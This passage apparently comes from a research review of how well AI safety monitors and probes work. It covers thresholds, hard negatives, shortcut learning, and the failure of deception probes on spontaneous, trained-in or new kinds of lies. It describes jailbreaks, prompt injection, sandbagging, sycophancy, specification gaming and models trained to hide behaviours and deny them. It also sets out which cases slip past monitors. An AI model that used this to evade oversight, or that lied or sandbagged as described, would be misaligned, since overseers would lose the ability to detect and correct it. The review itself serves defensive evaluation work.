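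Real monitors can come close to this extreme. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that look inside a model for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get content the model would normally refuse. One monitor, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.918 against a family of attacks on Llama 3 that append a string of odd text to a harmful request. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 1 attack in 500. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of attacks from the same family at an actual false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold.

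These 500 attacks all used the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama 3, though it caught 97% of the same requests without the added text.

A monitor can also become more useful while its AUROC falls. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a monitor to predict whether a model will refuse a request, then retrained it to focus on the part of the ROC curve with few false positives. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate under 10%, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt with a 5% limit greatly reduced sensitivity.

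### Thresholds set on clean text

A developer who sets the threshold on curated prompts may see a very different false positive rate with real users, who make typos, paste in fragments and switch languages. In the worked example, if real users' harmless prompts scored half a point higher than the clean negatives, the threshold of 2.33 would flag 3.4% of them instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to 2.83 would restore the 1% rate but cut sensitivity for blatant positives from 75% to 57%. The half-point shift would lower the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.96.

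Tehabsim and colleagues measured this on four language models. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts, based on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts written by real users. On ToxicChat, one collection of such prompts, MTK flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the model, and a linear activation probe flagged 12% to 20%. On a second collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and model flagged more than 5%.

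Sample size does not explain the difference. With only 200 prompts to set a threshold, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, MTK produced fewer false alarms than it did with the Dolly threshold.

Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts largely fixed the false positives, but the stricter threshold also missed more attacks. For the probe on Llama 2, the false positive rate fell from 20% to 4%, and average sensitivity across 12 families of attack fell from 95% to 71%. Reporting the 95% sensitivity alongside the intended 5% false positive rate would therefore have overstated the probe's accuracy outside the curated test.

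Even a threshold that raises no alarms in calibration may fail on new material. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that judges AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. Its threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. On harmless replies to new kinds of request, drawn from sources in new formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. For the first model, it also caught only 1 of 19 problems, while a looser threshold had caught 11.

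### Shortcuts in contrived training data

If every sabotage transcript in a monitor's training data came from a model following an instruction to sabotage, the monitor could learn to detect signs of the instruction. Those signs are a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the contrived data but may be missing when a model misbehaves without being told to.

In the worked example, a shortcut could add two points to the score of every staged positive. Subtle sabotage would then average 3 and look like an easy case to the developer. Without the shortcut, the same sabotage would average 1, and sensitivity would fall from 75% to 9%.

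If a shortcut has raised the AUROC of every pairing, the developer needs new test cases that lack the cue, because changing the shares or the threshold won't correct the result. Those changes do work for the other two sources of inflation. If the case mix is wrong but the test includes every relevant type, the developer can recalculate the AUROC with more realistic shares. If the threshold is wrong, the developer can reset it on real traffic.

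This problem has no exact counterpart in fixed laboratory tests. The BNP test for heart failure measures the same substance no matter which patients a study enrolls, but a learned monitor's training examples determine what it responds to.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a small example of contrived data affecting a monitor in this way. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of 1,600 harmless and malicious reference prompts. On Llama 2, three of the malicious prompts were stray pieces of formatting. Across 50 random versions of the bank, the AUROC for the odd-text attacks tended to rise with the number of these fragments (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the fragments with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing other malicious prompts made much less difference. But the fragments mainly affected the ranking and did not explain why MTK caught so few of these attacks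 at the 5% threshold.

Developers can make some shortcuts harder for a probe to learn. Zhang and colleagues had a model write extra dialogues to train the AgentDecept probes, and they asked for an honest counterpart to each deceptive one so that a probe could not separate the two just by recognizing model-written text.

### False alarms per turn, detections per run

The AgentDecept probes show that a monitor can have an AUROC near 1 and still detect poorly, and that a false positive rate can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of agents' work through a second, openly available model and trained the probes on that model's activations. A probe scores each token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest token score. The test set contained 37 runs in which a Gemini agent had made a false claim to the user and 295 runs with no such claim.

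The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had 0.943. Their sensitivity depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positive rate per harmless turn | False claims caught | All deception caught | Harmless 16-turn runs flagged, if turns were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% | 28% |
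| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% | 56% |

With so few positives, the 18.9% is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%.

The first column counts turns, and the next two count whole runs, which average 16 turns in this benchmark. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless turns, and turns are independent, the chance that it flags at least one turn in a harmless 16-turn run is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. Deceptive runs have the same number of turns, so under the same assumption, a monitor that assigned scores at random would flag 15% of them at the 1% setting, not far below the probe's 18.9%.

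However, turns in the same run are unlikely to be independent. An unusual task may trigger several false alarms in one run while other runs have none. Gao gives limits that hold however the turns depend on each other. If a harmless task has *n* chances for a false alarm, each with probability *p*, the false alarm rate per task lies between *p* and *n* × *p*. For 16 turns at 1% each, the rate is between 1% and 16%.

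The AUROC narrows this range if Zhang and colleagues calculated it on whole runs, as the run scores suggest. At the 1% setting, the probe missed 81.1% of the false claims, so by the limit on miss rates and false positives, it flagged at most 0.021/0.811, or about 2.6%, of harmless runs. The true share would then be well below 15%, with false alarms concentrated in a few runs. At the 5% setting, the probe missed nothing, so the same calculation gives no limit, and the share of harmless runs it flagged while catching all 37 false claims remains unknown. Answering this would have required a false positive rate per run.

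Gao's own experiment counted both detections and false alarms by task. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns to an agent. The agent tried each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole task. One activation probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. But with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had followed the attacker's instructions at least once. Gao had planned on at least 40 such tasks and considers the sample too small for a firm conclusion. Counting ten attempts together is also a demanding standard, which suits systems that retry tasks but not those that run once.

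Testing a strict threshold also requires many independent harmless cases. By Gao's formula, a tester needs at least 59 to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false positive rate under 5%. For a 1% limit, it gives 299, slightly more than the number of harmless runs in the AgentDecept test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a looser rule. It does not report sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases, where a single false positive would exceed the limit.

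### When misbehavior is rare

Computer security researchers faced this combination of rare events and mismatched units long before anyone monitored language models. An intrusion detection system scans a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about 10 records. So only about 20 of the million records, or 1 in 50,000, relate to an intrusion.

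Even if the system detected every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detected a more plausible 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real at the same false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds low, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to the alarms at that rate. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before that point.

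When misbehavior is rare, at least half of a monitor's flags will be correct only if its false positive rate is no higher than about its sensitivity times the prevalence of misbehavior. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a monitor that catches 75% of misbehavior needs a false positive rate below about 0.075%, and one that catches 22% needs a rate below about 0.022%.

Raising the threshold to reach such rates lowers sensitivity further. The staged test in the worked example implies that the developer could set a threshold at which half of the flags are real and still catch about 35% of misbehavior. With the mix of cases in actual use, the monitor would catch about 1.2% at such a threshold, because the hard negatives push it to a level that almost no subtle positive reaches. The exact figures depend on scores following a bell curve even at the extremes, which real scores may not do.

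Axelsson recognized that the answer depends on the unit. He grouped the log records into "events" of 10 for his calculation, and noted that a more careful study would use different units for different detectors and kinds of intrusion.

He also noticed a problem with the negatives in the most ambitious evaluation of the time, which the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored. When the evaluators tried new kinds of attack, the systems' detection rates fell sharply, but their false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks between training and testing but kept the same sort of harmless background traffic. A system with too narrow a model of normal activity would have handled that traffic well, but could still have raised many false alarms when legitimate users did something new. He could not check this because US export restrictions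 prevented him from getting the data.

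## What happens to false alarms when harmless cases resemble harmful ones?

Axelsson could not check whether intrusion detectors would raise more alarms when legitimate users did something new. Researchers can run this check on AI monitors with *hard negatives*, which are harmless cases that share words, form or context with harmful ones. Monitors that rarely flag ordinary text often flag more than half of hard negatives.

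### Taking the harm out of a malicious prompt

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts, starting with the usual case-control design. The malicious prompts came from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain blatant requests for help with crimes and attacks. The harmless ones came from collections of everyday instructions and factual questions, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They recorded a language model's activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a simple classifier on them to separate the two groups. Its accuracy on prompts held back from training was consistently above 98%.

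They then tried a *naive Bayes* classifier, which needs no language model. It counts how often each word or short phrase appears in the malicious and harmless training prompts, and uses those counts to classify new prompts. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets. This doesn't prove that the probes also relied on words, but when word counts alone score this well, a probe's high accuracy on the same test can't show that it does anything more.

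Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence's form and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probe accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original prompts to between 8% and 37% on the new ones. Every error on the new prompts is a false alarm, so the false positive rate was 63% to 92%. A probe that recognized harm would have called almost all of these prompts harmless.

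(One sentence in the paper implies that a good probe should do worse on the new prompts, which would make sense only if they still counted as malicious. The rest of the analysis treats them as harmless.)

GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to break up their sentence patterns, and most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | Source of the original prompts | False positive rate after the swap | After the swap and paraphrase |
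|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of malicious prompts. That seems right, but paraphrasing changes many features at once. GPT-4o's rewording may also have made the prompts more like Alpaca's, since a language model wrote those too.

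Dangerous-sounding words also caused false alarms. The XSTest collection includes 250 harmless prompts that contain such words, for example "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of malicious prompts and tested them on others. Across seven models, the probes caught 0% to 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly.

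### Case mix or shortcuts?

The false alarms on swapped prompts and on XSTest involve both the mix of test cases and the shortcuts the probes learned. The original test contained no harmless prompts of these kinds, so its false positive rate could not include these errors. A better mix of test cases would correct the measurement but would not fix the probes, which failed because certain words and phrasings in their training data almost always came with the label "malicious".

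The misses on unseen collections are mainly due to shortcuts, since AdvBench's prompts are not subtle. Probes trained on some AdvBench prompts classified others with at least 99% accuracy, and the language models labeled more than 99% of the prompts correctly when asked directly. One possible cause of the misses is that the two malicious training collections are mostly questions, whereas AdvBench, like much of Alpaca, consists of commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious would miss most of AdvBench.

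Using an earlier layer of the model did not solve the problem on unseen collections, and neither logistic regression nor a small neural network did much better on the swapped prompts. But Wang and colleagues tested only probes that read a single token, not ones that combine information from every token, as the probes for Gemini do. They also did not test probes trained on hard negatives. Each collection supplied at most 500 prompts, all in English, and they ran the swap on only three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They reported accuracy at a single threshold, so a probe that ranked prompts fairly well could still appear to fail completely.

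Wang and colleagues also argue that language models understand harm and that probes fail to use this understanding. Their evidence is that the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate when asked whether a prompt was malicious. But they asked only about the original malicious prompts and ordinary instructions, the same easy mix of cases on which the probes scored 98%.

### Probes with better training

Later research suggests that narrow training explains some of the failure on unseen collections. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 benchmarks and left each one out of training in turn. Its probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench when HarmBench was left out. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model had caught only 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on the training data. AUROC and sensitivity are different measures, so these results aren't directly comparable,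 but 0.81 is well above the 0.5 expected from chance.

The AUROC rose to 0.91 when David and Fomin added a short instruction after the prompt, asking the model to classify it. Such instructions helped by up to about 4 points on average across benchmarks. The probe ranked prompts about as well when the instruction named meaningless classes "A" and "B" as when it named "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. They also compared every set of attacks with the same pool of harmless prompts, so their results provide little evidence about hard negatives.

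Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested hard negatives more directly, with 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, analyzing a malicious program during an authorized investigation involves much of the same vocabulary as preparing to deploy it. Schwarz trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, set thresholds to catch about 95% of AdvBench, and applied them unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs:

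| Type of probe | Harmful requests caught | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Matched harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 94% to 100% | 0% to 1.2% | 69% to 99% |
| Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers | 20% to 67% | 0% | 0% to 21% |

The simplest probes caught almost all of the harmful requests, but they also flagged most of the harmless ones. The other probes raised fewer false alarms but missed at least a third of the harmful requests.

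This problem did not show up on XSTest, where the simplest probes had almost no false alarms, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40% to 80%. The two studies used different training data, tokens and thresholds, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. A monitor that handles the alarming words in XSTest may still raise false alarms on harmless work that closely resembles an attack.

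The simplest probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when the harmless requests came from XSTest, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the matched pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so the probes did respond to the difference. But scores also varied between topics, and a monitor has to use the same threshold for every topic. Even after Schwarz reset the thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%.

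Word-count classifiers did much worse, with their AUROC falling from about 0.98 to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. So Schwarz's probes had learned something beyond word counts, even though word counts can come close to a probe on an easy test.

### Training on hard negatives

If shortcuts cause the false alarms, training on harmless cases with the same cues should reduce them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested this with six models on AgentDojo, the hidden-instruction benchmark that Gao also used.

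In the standard test for such probes, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injected instruction, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore differ in how far the task has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used seven numbers describing only position and length, with no access to the text or the model's activations, and it had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

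They then added two kinds of harmless case to the probes' training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. These are the median false positive rates at the default threshold, in applications the probes had trained on:

| Harmless case | Standard training | With the added cases |
|---|---|---|
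| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction meant for a person | 90% | 33% |

The improvement extended to harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, even though no probe had trained on them. Clean twins mainly made the probes less dependent on position, while look-alikes mainly made them less dependent on formatting. The improved probes still flagged 49% of look-alikes whose format had appeared in training only in attacks.

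In these applications, the improved probes reduced false alarms without missing more attacks. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, they caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probes. Most of that gain came from a different fitting method rather than the new data. False alarms also stayed low in applications left out of training, but there the improved probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

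The standard probes flagged 98% of look-alikes at the default threshold, but 22% at the stricter 1% threshold. A developer who sets a strict threshold on normal traffic can therefore avoid many of these false alarms without retraining the probe.

More harmless training data may not be enough if a probe's design makes it react to isolated words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that detect help with chemical and biological weapons. Earlier probes had trained on plenty of harmless scientific text but still raised false alarms when sensitive terms came up in harmless discussions. He and colleagues attribute this to scoring rules that let a few tokens determine the result, so they trained a probe to base its score on several stretches of text. Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate rose by about 36%, while the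 AUROC, already 0.974, rose by less than 0.01.

Wang and colleagues' results are for a simple probe trained on blatant attacks and ordinary instructions, so they don't necessarily apply to all probes. Better training data and scoring rules can remove many of the false alarms.

### Paired cases for language-model monitors

Language models that review transcripts also have trouble with harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. Yang and colleagues studied this with the 1,505 pairs of answers in AutoMonitor-Bench. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so a monitor can't tell them apart by topic.

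The pairs cover three kinds of misbehavior. For safety violations, which include insecure code, people had already compared the two answers to each harmful question. For sycophancy, where the planted hint was a wrong answer, Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the model that produced it answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, where a model exploits a weakness in how its work is judged, two reviewers had to agree that the answer was gaming the task and not just a mistake.

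Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and false positive rates varied almost as widely. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). They give exact figures for four models, with one prompt that asked for a yes-or-no judgment and another that also asked for quoted evidence:

| Monitor | Miss rate, yes or no | False positive rate, yes or no | Miss rate, with evidence | False positive rate, with evidence |
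|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

With the yes-or-no prompt, the two error rates average about 25% to 35%, compared with 50% for random flagging. Asking for evidence mostly made the monitors flag more cases. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both error rates.

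False alarms were most common for specification gaming, where these four monitors flagged 47% to 65% of the harmless answers. For sycophancy they flagged only 14% to 25%, but all four missed more sycophancy than gaming.

A low false positive rate on hard negatives can also mean that a monitor has stopped flagging cases of that kind, harmful or not. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect insecure code, its false positive rate on programs that might be gaming their tests fell from 35% to 6%, but its miss rate rose from 49% to 86%.

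The paired negatives are not a sample of normal work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they put "verifiability over distributional naturalness" when constructing the gaming cases. Many requests contain bait, such as a remark that the checker won't verify references, which may make a monitor more likely to flag any answer that follows. Some labels are also doubtful, because the answer people prefer out of two responses to a harmful request may still be harmful. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore be correct.

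These false positive rates therefore come from difficult cases in which a temptation was present, and they can't reliably predict how many alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary use. The tests also focused on models costing less than $10 per million output tokens, which are weaker than the Claude Opus models that Anthropic uses to review its agents. The benchmark is better suited to comparing monitors than to estimating how well the best current ones work.

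### What a set of hard negatives should contain

Each kind of hard negative tests whether a monitor depends on a particular cue, so a useful set needs several:

| Harmless case | Cue it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with alarming words | Vocabulary | Killing a Python process |
| Prompt in the same sentence form as a malicious one | Phrasing | Making bread instead of a bomb |
| Legitimate work on the same topic | Subject matter | Analyzing malware in an authorized investigation |
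| Harmless text in an attack's format | Formatting and length | A notice laid out like a prompt injection |
| Same point in the same task, without misbehavior | Position and context | A clean run of an agent's task |

Developers should write some hard negatives (harmless cases that resemble harmful ones) and collect others from people who do the kind of work the cases describe, because invented pairs of harmless and harmful cases can contain patterns of their own. They should also keep some kinds of hard negative out of training, to test whether an improvement extends to kinds the monitor hasn't seen.

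False positive rates for hard negatives need to be reported separately from those for ordinary traffic, because a combined rate depends on how many of each the developer included. Kramár and colleagues did this for the Gemini probes, measuring false positives on hard negatives, which were harmless security requests, separately from those on everyday prompts. On Schwarz's main set of matched requests, the lowest false positive rate among the simplest probes was 69%. If half the harmless requests at a security company were of this kind, that probe would block about a third of the company's legitimate requests. If only 1 in 1,000 were, as might be true of general chat, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall false positive rate.

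A word-count classifier, which runs in seconds on an ordinary computer, can check both the monitor's test and the hard negatives. To check the test, the developer trains the classifier on the same data as the monitor and runs it on the same test. If it scores nearly as well as the monitor, the test is too easy to show that the monitor has learned more than vocabulary.

For the second check, the developer trains a word-count classifier on some of the matched pairs and tests it on the rest. Schwarz's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95, so the harmful and harmless requests still differed noticeably in wording. Probes trained on the pairs reached 0.98 or more, but part of that performance could come from the same differences in wording.

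Word counts would not have revealed the position cue that Kale and Vishwanath found, so tests of agent monitors also need a baseline that uses only length and position.

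## What happens to detection when misbehavior is subtle, unprompted or of a new kind?

Hard negatives test how often a monitor raises false alarms. To test how often it misses misbehavior, researchers need examples that differ from the usual staged ones, such as lies the model wasn't told to tell or kinds of failure the monitor wasn't trained on. Detection often falls sharply on these examples, although a large study from October 2026 found much better results.

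A monitor's accuracy may fall on new cases because they are harder for any monitor, which is a spectrum effect. It may also fall because the monitor learned shortcuts and misses new cases that are no harder to detect, which is a *failure to transfer*. Researchers can tell the two apart by training a second monitor on the new cases. If it does well, the cases were detectable and the first monitor failed to transfer. If it also does poorly, the cases are probably hard. More varied training data may fix a failure to transfer, but it won't help a monitor detect misbehavior that leaves no signs.

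### How an instruction gives a lie away

The easiest way to make a model lie is to tell it to in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. A monitor that reads the whole transcript can then catch the lie just by noticing the instruction. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes some of its own test cases trivial. Testers can hide the system prompt from the monitor, as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) did for a language model that reviewed transcripts.

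Hiding the prompt does not work for a probe, because a model's activations at each token depend on all the text before it. Even a probe that reads activations only from the answer can pick up traces of an earlier instruction.

Some researchers train probes on exactly these traces. In a design from the research organization Apollo Research, the training examples are unfinished statements of fact, such as "The blue whale is the...". Each statement appears once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be deceptive. Since the statement is the same both times, the probe can separate the two only by the effect of the prompt. That effect may resemble what happens when a model lies without being prompted to, but the training data can't show whether it does.

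### Lies nobody asked for

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deceptive answers, so that costly reviewers would need to check only the suspicious ones. Each scenario gave a model a role and a damaging fact, and a user then asked about it. Most of the lies followed an added instruction to deceive, but sometimes the model misled the user without being told to. The probes' overall AUROC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion.

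Hollinsworth and colleagues then separated the two kinds of lie and compared each lie with a truthful answer from the same scenario. Instructed lies scored higher than the truthful answer in 90% to 100% of pairs. Spontaneous lies did so much less often, and 50% would be chance:

| Model | Probe trained on the model's own answers | Probe trained on answers from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 54% |
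| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 53% |

At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

The overall AUROC did not show this because spontaneous lies were only 9% of the smaller model's lies in the test and 4% of the larger model's. At 4%, ranking every spontaneous lie at random would lower the overall AUROC by only about 0.02.

Because the lies the detector missed are subtle, Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that it is broken. Many of the lies mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In one scenario, a religious leader asks how safely a logistics system has handled donated goods, and the system has information that explosives passed through its checkpoint undetected. The "deceptive" answer discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so it probably isn't a lie, and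 the detector scores both answers 0.09.

The table also compares training on the monitored model's own outputs (*on-policy*) with training on text written by a person or another model (*off-policy*). A model may represent its own lies differently from lies it only reads. On-policy training helped, particularly for the larger model, so part of the shortfall came from off-policy probes failing to transfer to the model's own lies. But if the training data had the same mix as the test data, even the on-policy probes were trained almost entirely on instructed lies.

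Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on each kind of lie separately. Some prompts told Llama 3.1 70B to be honest or to deceive, while others gave it only an incentive to deceive. These are the AUROCs:

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

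A probe trained on instructed lies scores 0.082 lower when tested on spontaneous ones. Training on spontaneous lies recovers 0.063 of that, so about three-quarters of the loss was a failure to transfer. The remaining 0.019 may come from a spectrum effect or from wrong labels. A language model labeled which answers were lies, and in a check of 120 answers it agreed with a human rater about 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

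Spontaneous lies were also better training material, since a probe trained on them caught instructed lies almost perfectly. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave fainter traces, so a probe trained to find them can easily detect blatant ones. Alternatively, the noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on peculiarities of one setting.

Two other results show how much a probe can depend on an instruction to lie. A probe that read only the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, had an AUROC of just 0.604 for spontaneous lies. Without an instruction, there was little sign in the prompt of whether the model was about to lie. Probes trained on instructed lies to name the type of deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

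Luikham's probes still detected spontaneous lies far better than Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did. One possible reason is that Luikham pooled answers from many scenarios. Models lie more often in some scenarios than in others, so a probe can score higher by recognizing those scenarios. Comparing two answers from the same scenario removes that advantage.

### When the kind of lie changes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo's design on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is explicitly told to lie. It was 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on factual questions from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a drug company's media specialist whose manager wants the public to hear about a packaging defect but not about possible contamination.

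An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, which means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.626, but a developer would need labeled examples of the new kind of lie to know to do this. Reversing the scores everywhere would also reduce the AUROC on the game from 0.984 to 0.016.

When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each of these datasets and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. This points to a failure to transfer rather than lies too faint to detect, although a probe trained this way may also benefit from shortcuts peculiar to the dataset.

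The wording of the training prompts affected detection more than anything else the researchers varied, including the model layer and the facts in the training statements. Using the best prompt pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. But the researchers picked those pairs after seeing the test results, so the gain is larger than a developer could expect. A single pair chosen in advance reached 0.721.

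In August 2026, probes transferred even worse in a test on five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The test used three datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.468, close to chance, across the 30 combinations of model, training dataset and different test dataset. Results varied widely between combinations. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually scored sandbagging lower than examples without it, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

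The role-play examples are free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote all the answers and the smaller models only read them, so the test provides little evidence of how well a probe would detect a small model's own lies.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) studied natural, incentivized, prompted and off-policy examples of eight behaviors. AUROC fell most for deception probes when the subject matter changed between training and testing.

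Training detectors on a model's own (on-policy) lies does not by itself solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on off-policy lies, so they collected on-policy ones in 12 settings. They first asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. The settings included sandbagging at chess, agreeing with a user's mistake, and giving a false explanation for an answer. The full dataset, which also includes some off-policy data, has about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families.

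They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. On types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more types of lie in training did not help the detectors recognize new types.

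Training on one kind of lie helped detect another more when the two looked similar. Training on cases where a model denied being able to read pictures made of text characters helped detect sandbagging at chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on other kinds of lie hardly helped detect it.

Labeling was also difficult, and about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. Many of the changes were in cases about agreeing with users, where the original method had counted random changes of answer as lies. Label errors probably can't explain the whole gap, because detection reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types with labels from the same process.

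Large models did much better without any training on these lies. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, and most models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This suggests that many of the lies were visible in the transcript and that the fine-tuned detectors had failed to transfer. But Qwen was judging its own lies and the Gemma detectors were judging Gemma's, so the cases differed. Some of the lies also followed explicit instructions, and the final labels came from another language model, which may agree with Qwen even where both are wrong.

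### Lies trained into a model

An AI could also learn during training to conceal something, and then do so without being instructed or pressured in the conversation. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One model assumed the user was a woman and used feminine word endings when translating into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender.

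They compared three detectors on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. The first was Apollo's probe. The second, a "did you lie?" probe, reads the model's activations as it answers that question. The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the possible lie and looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer yes. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives medians:

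| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
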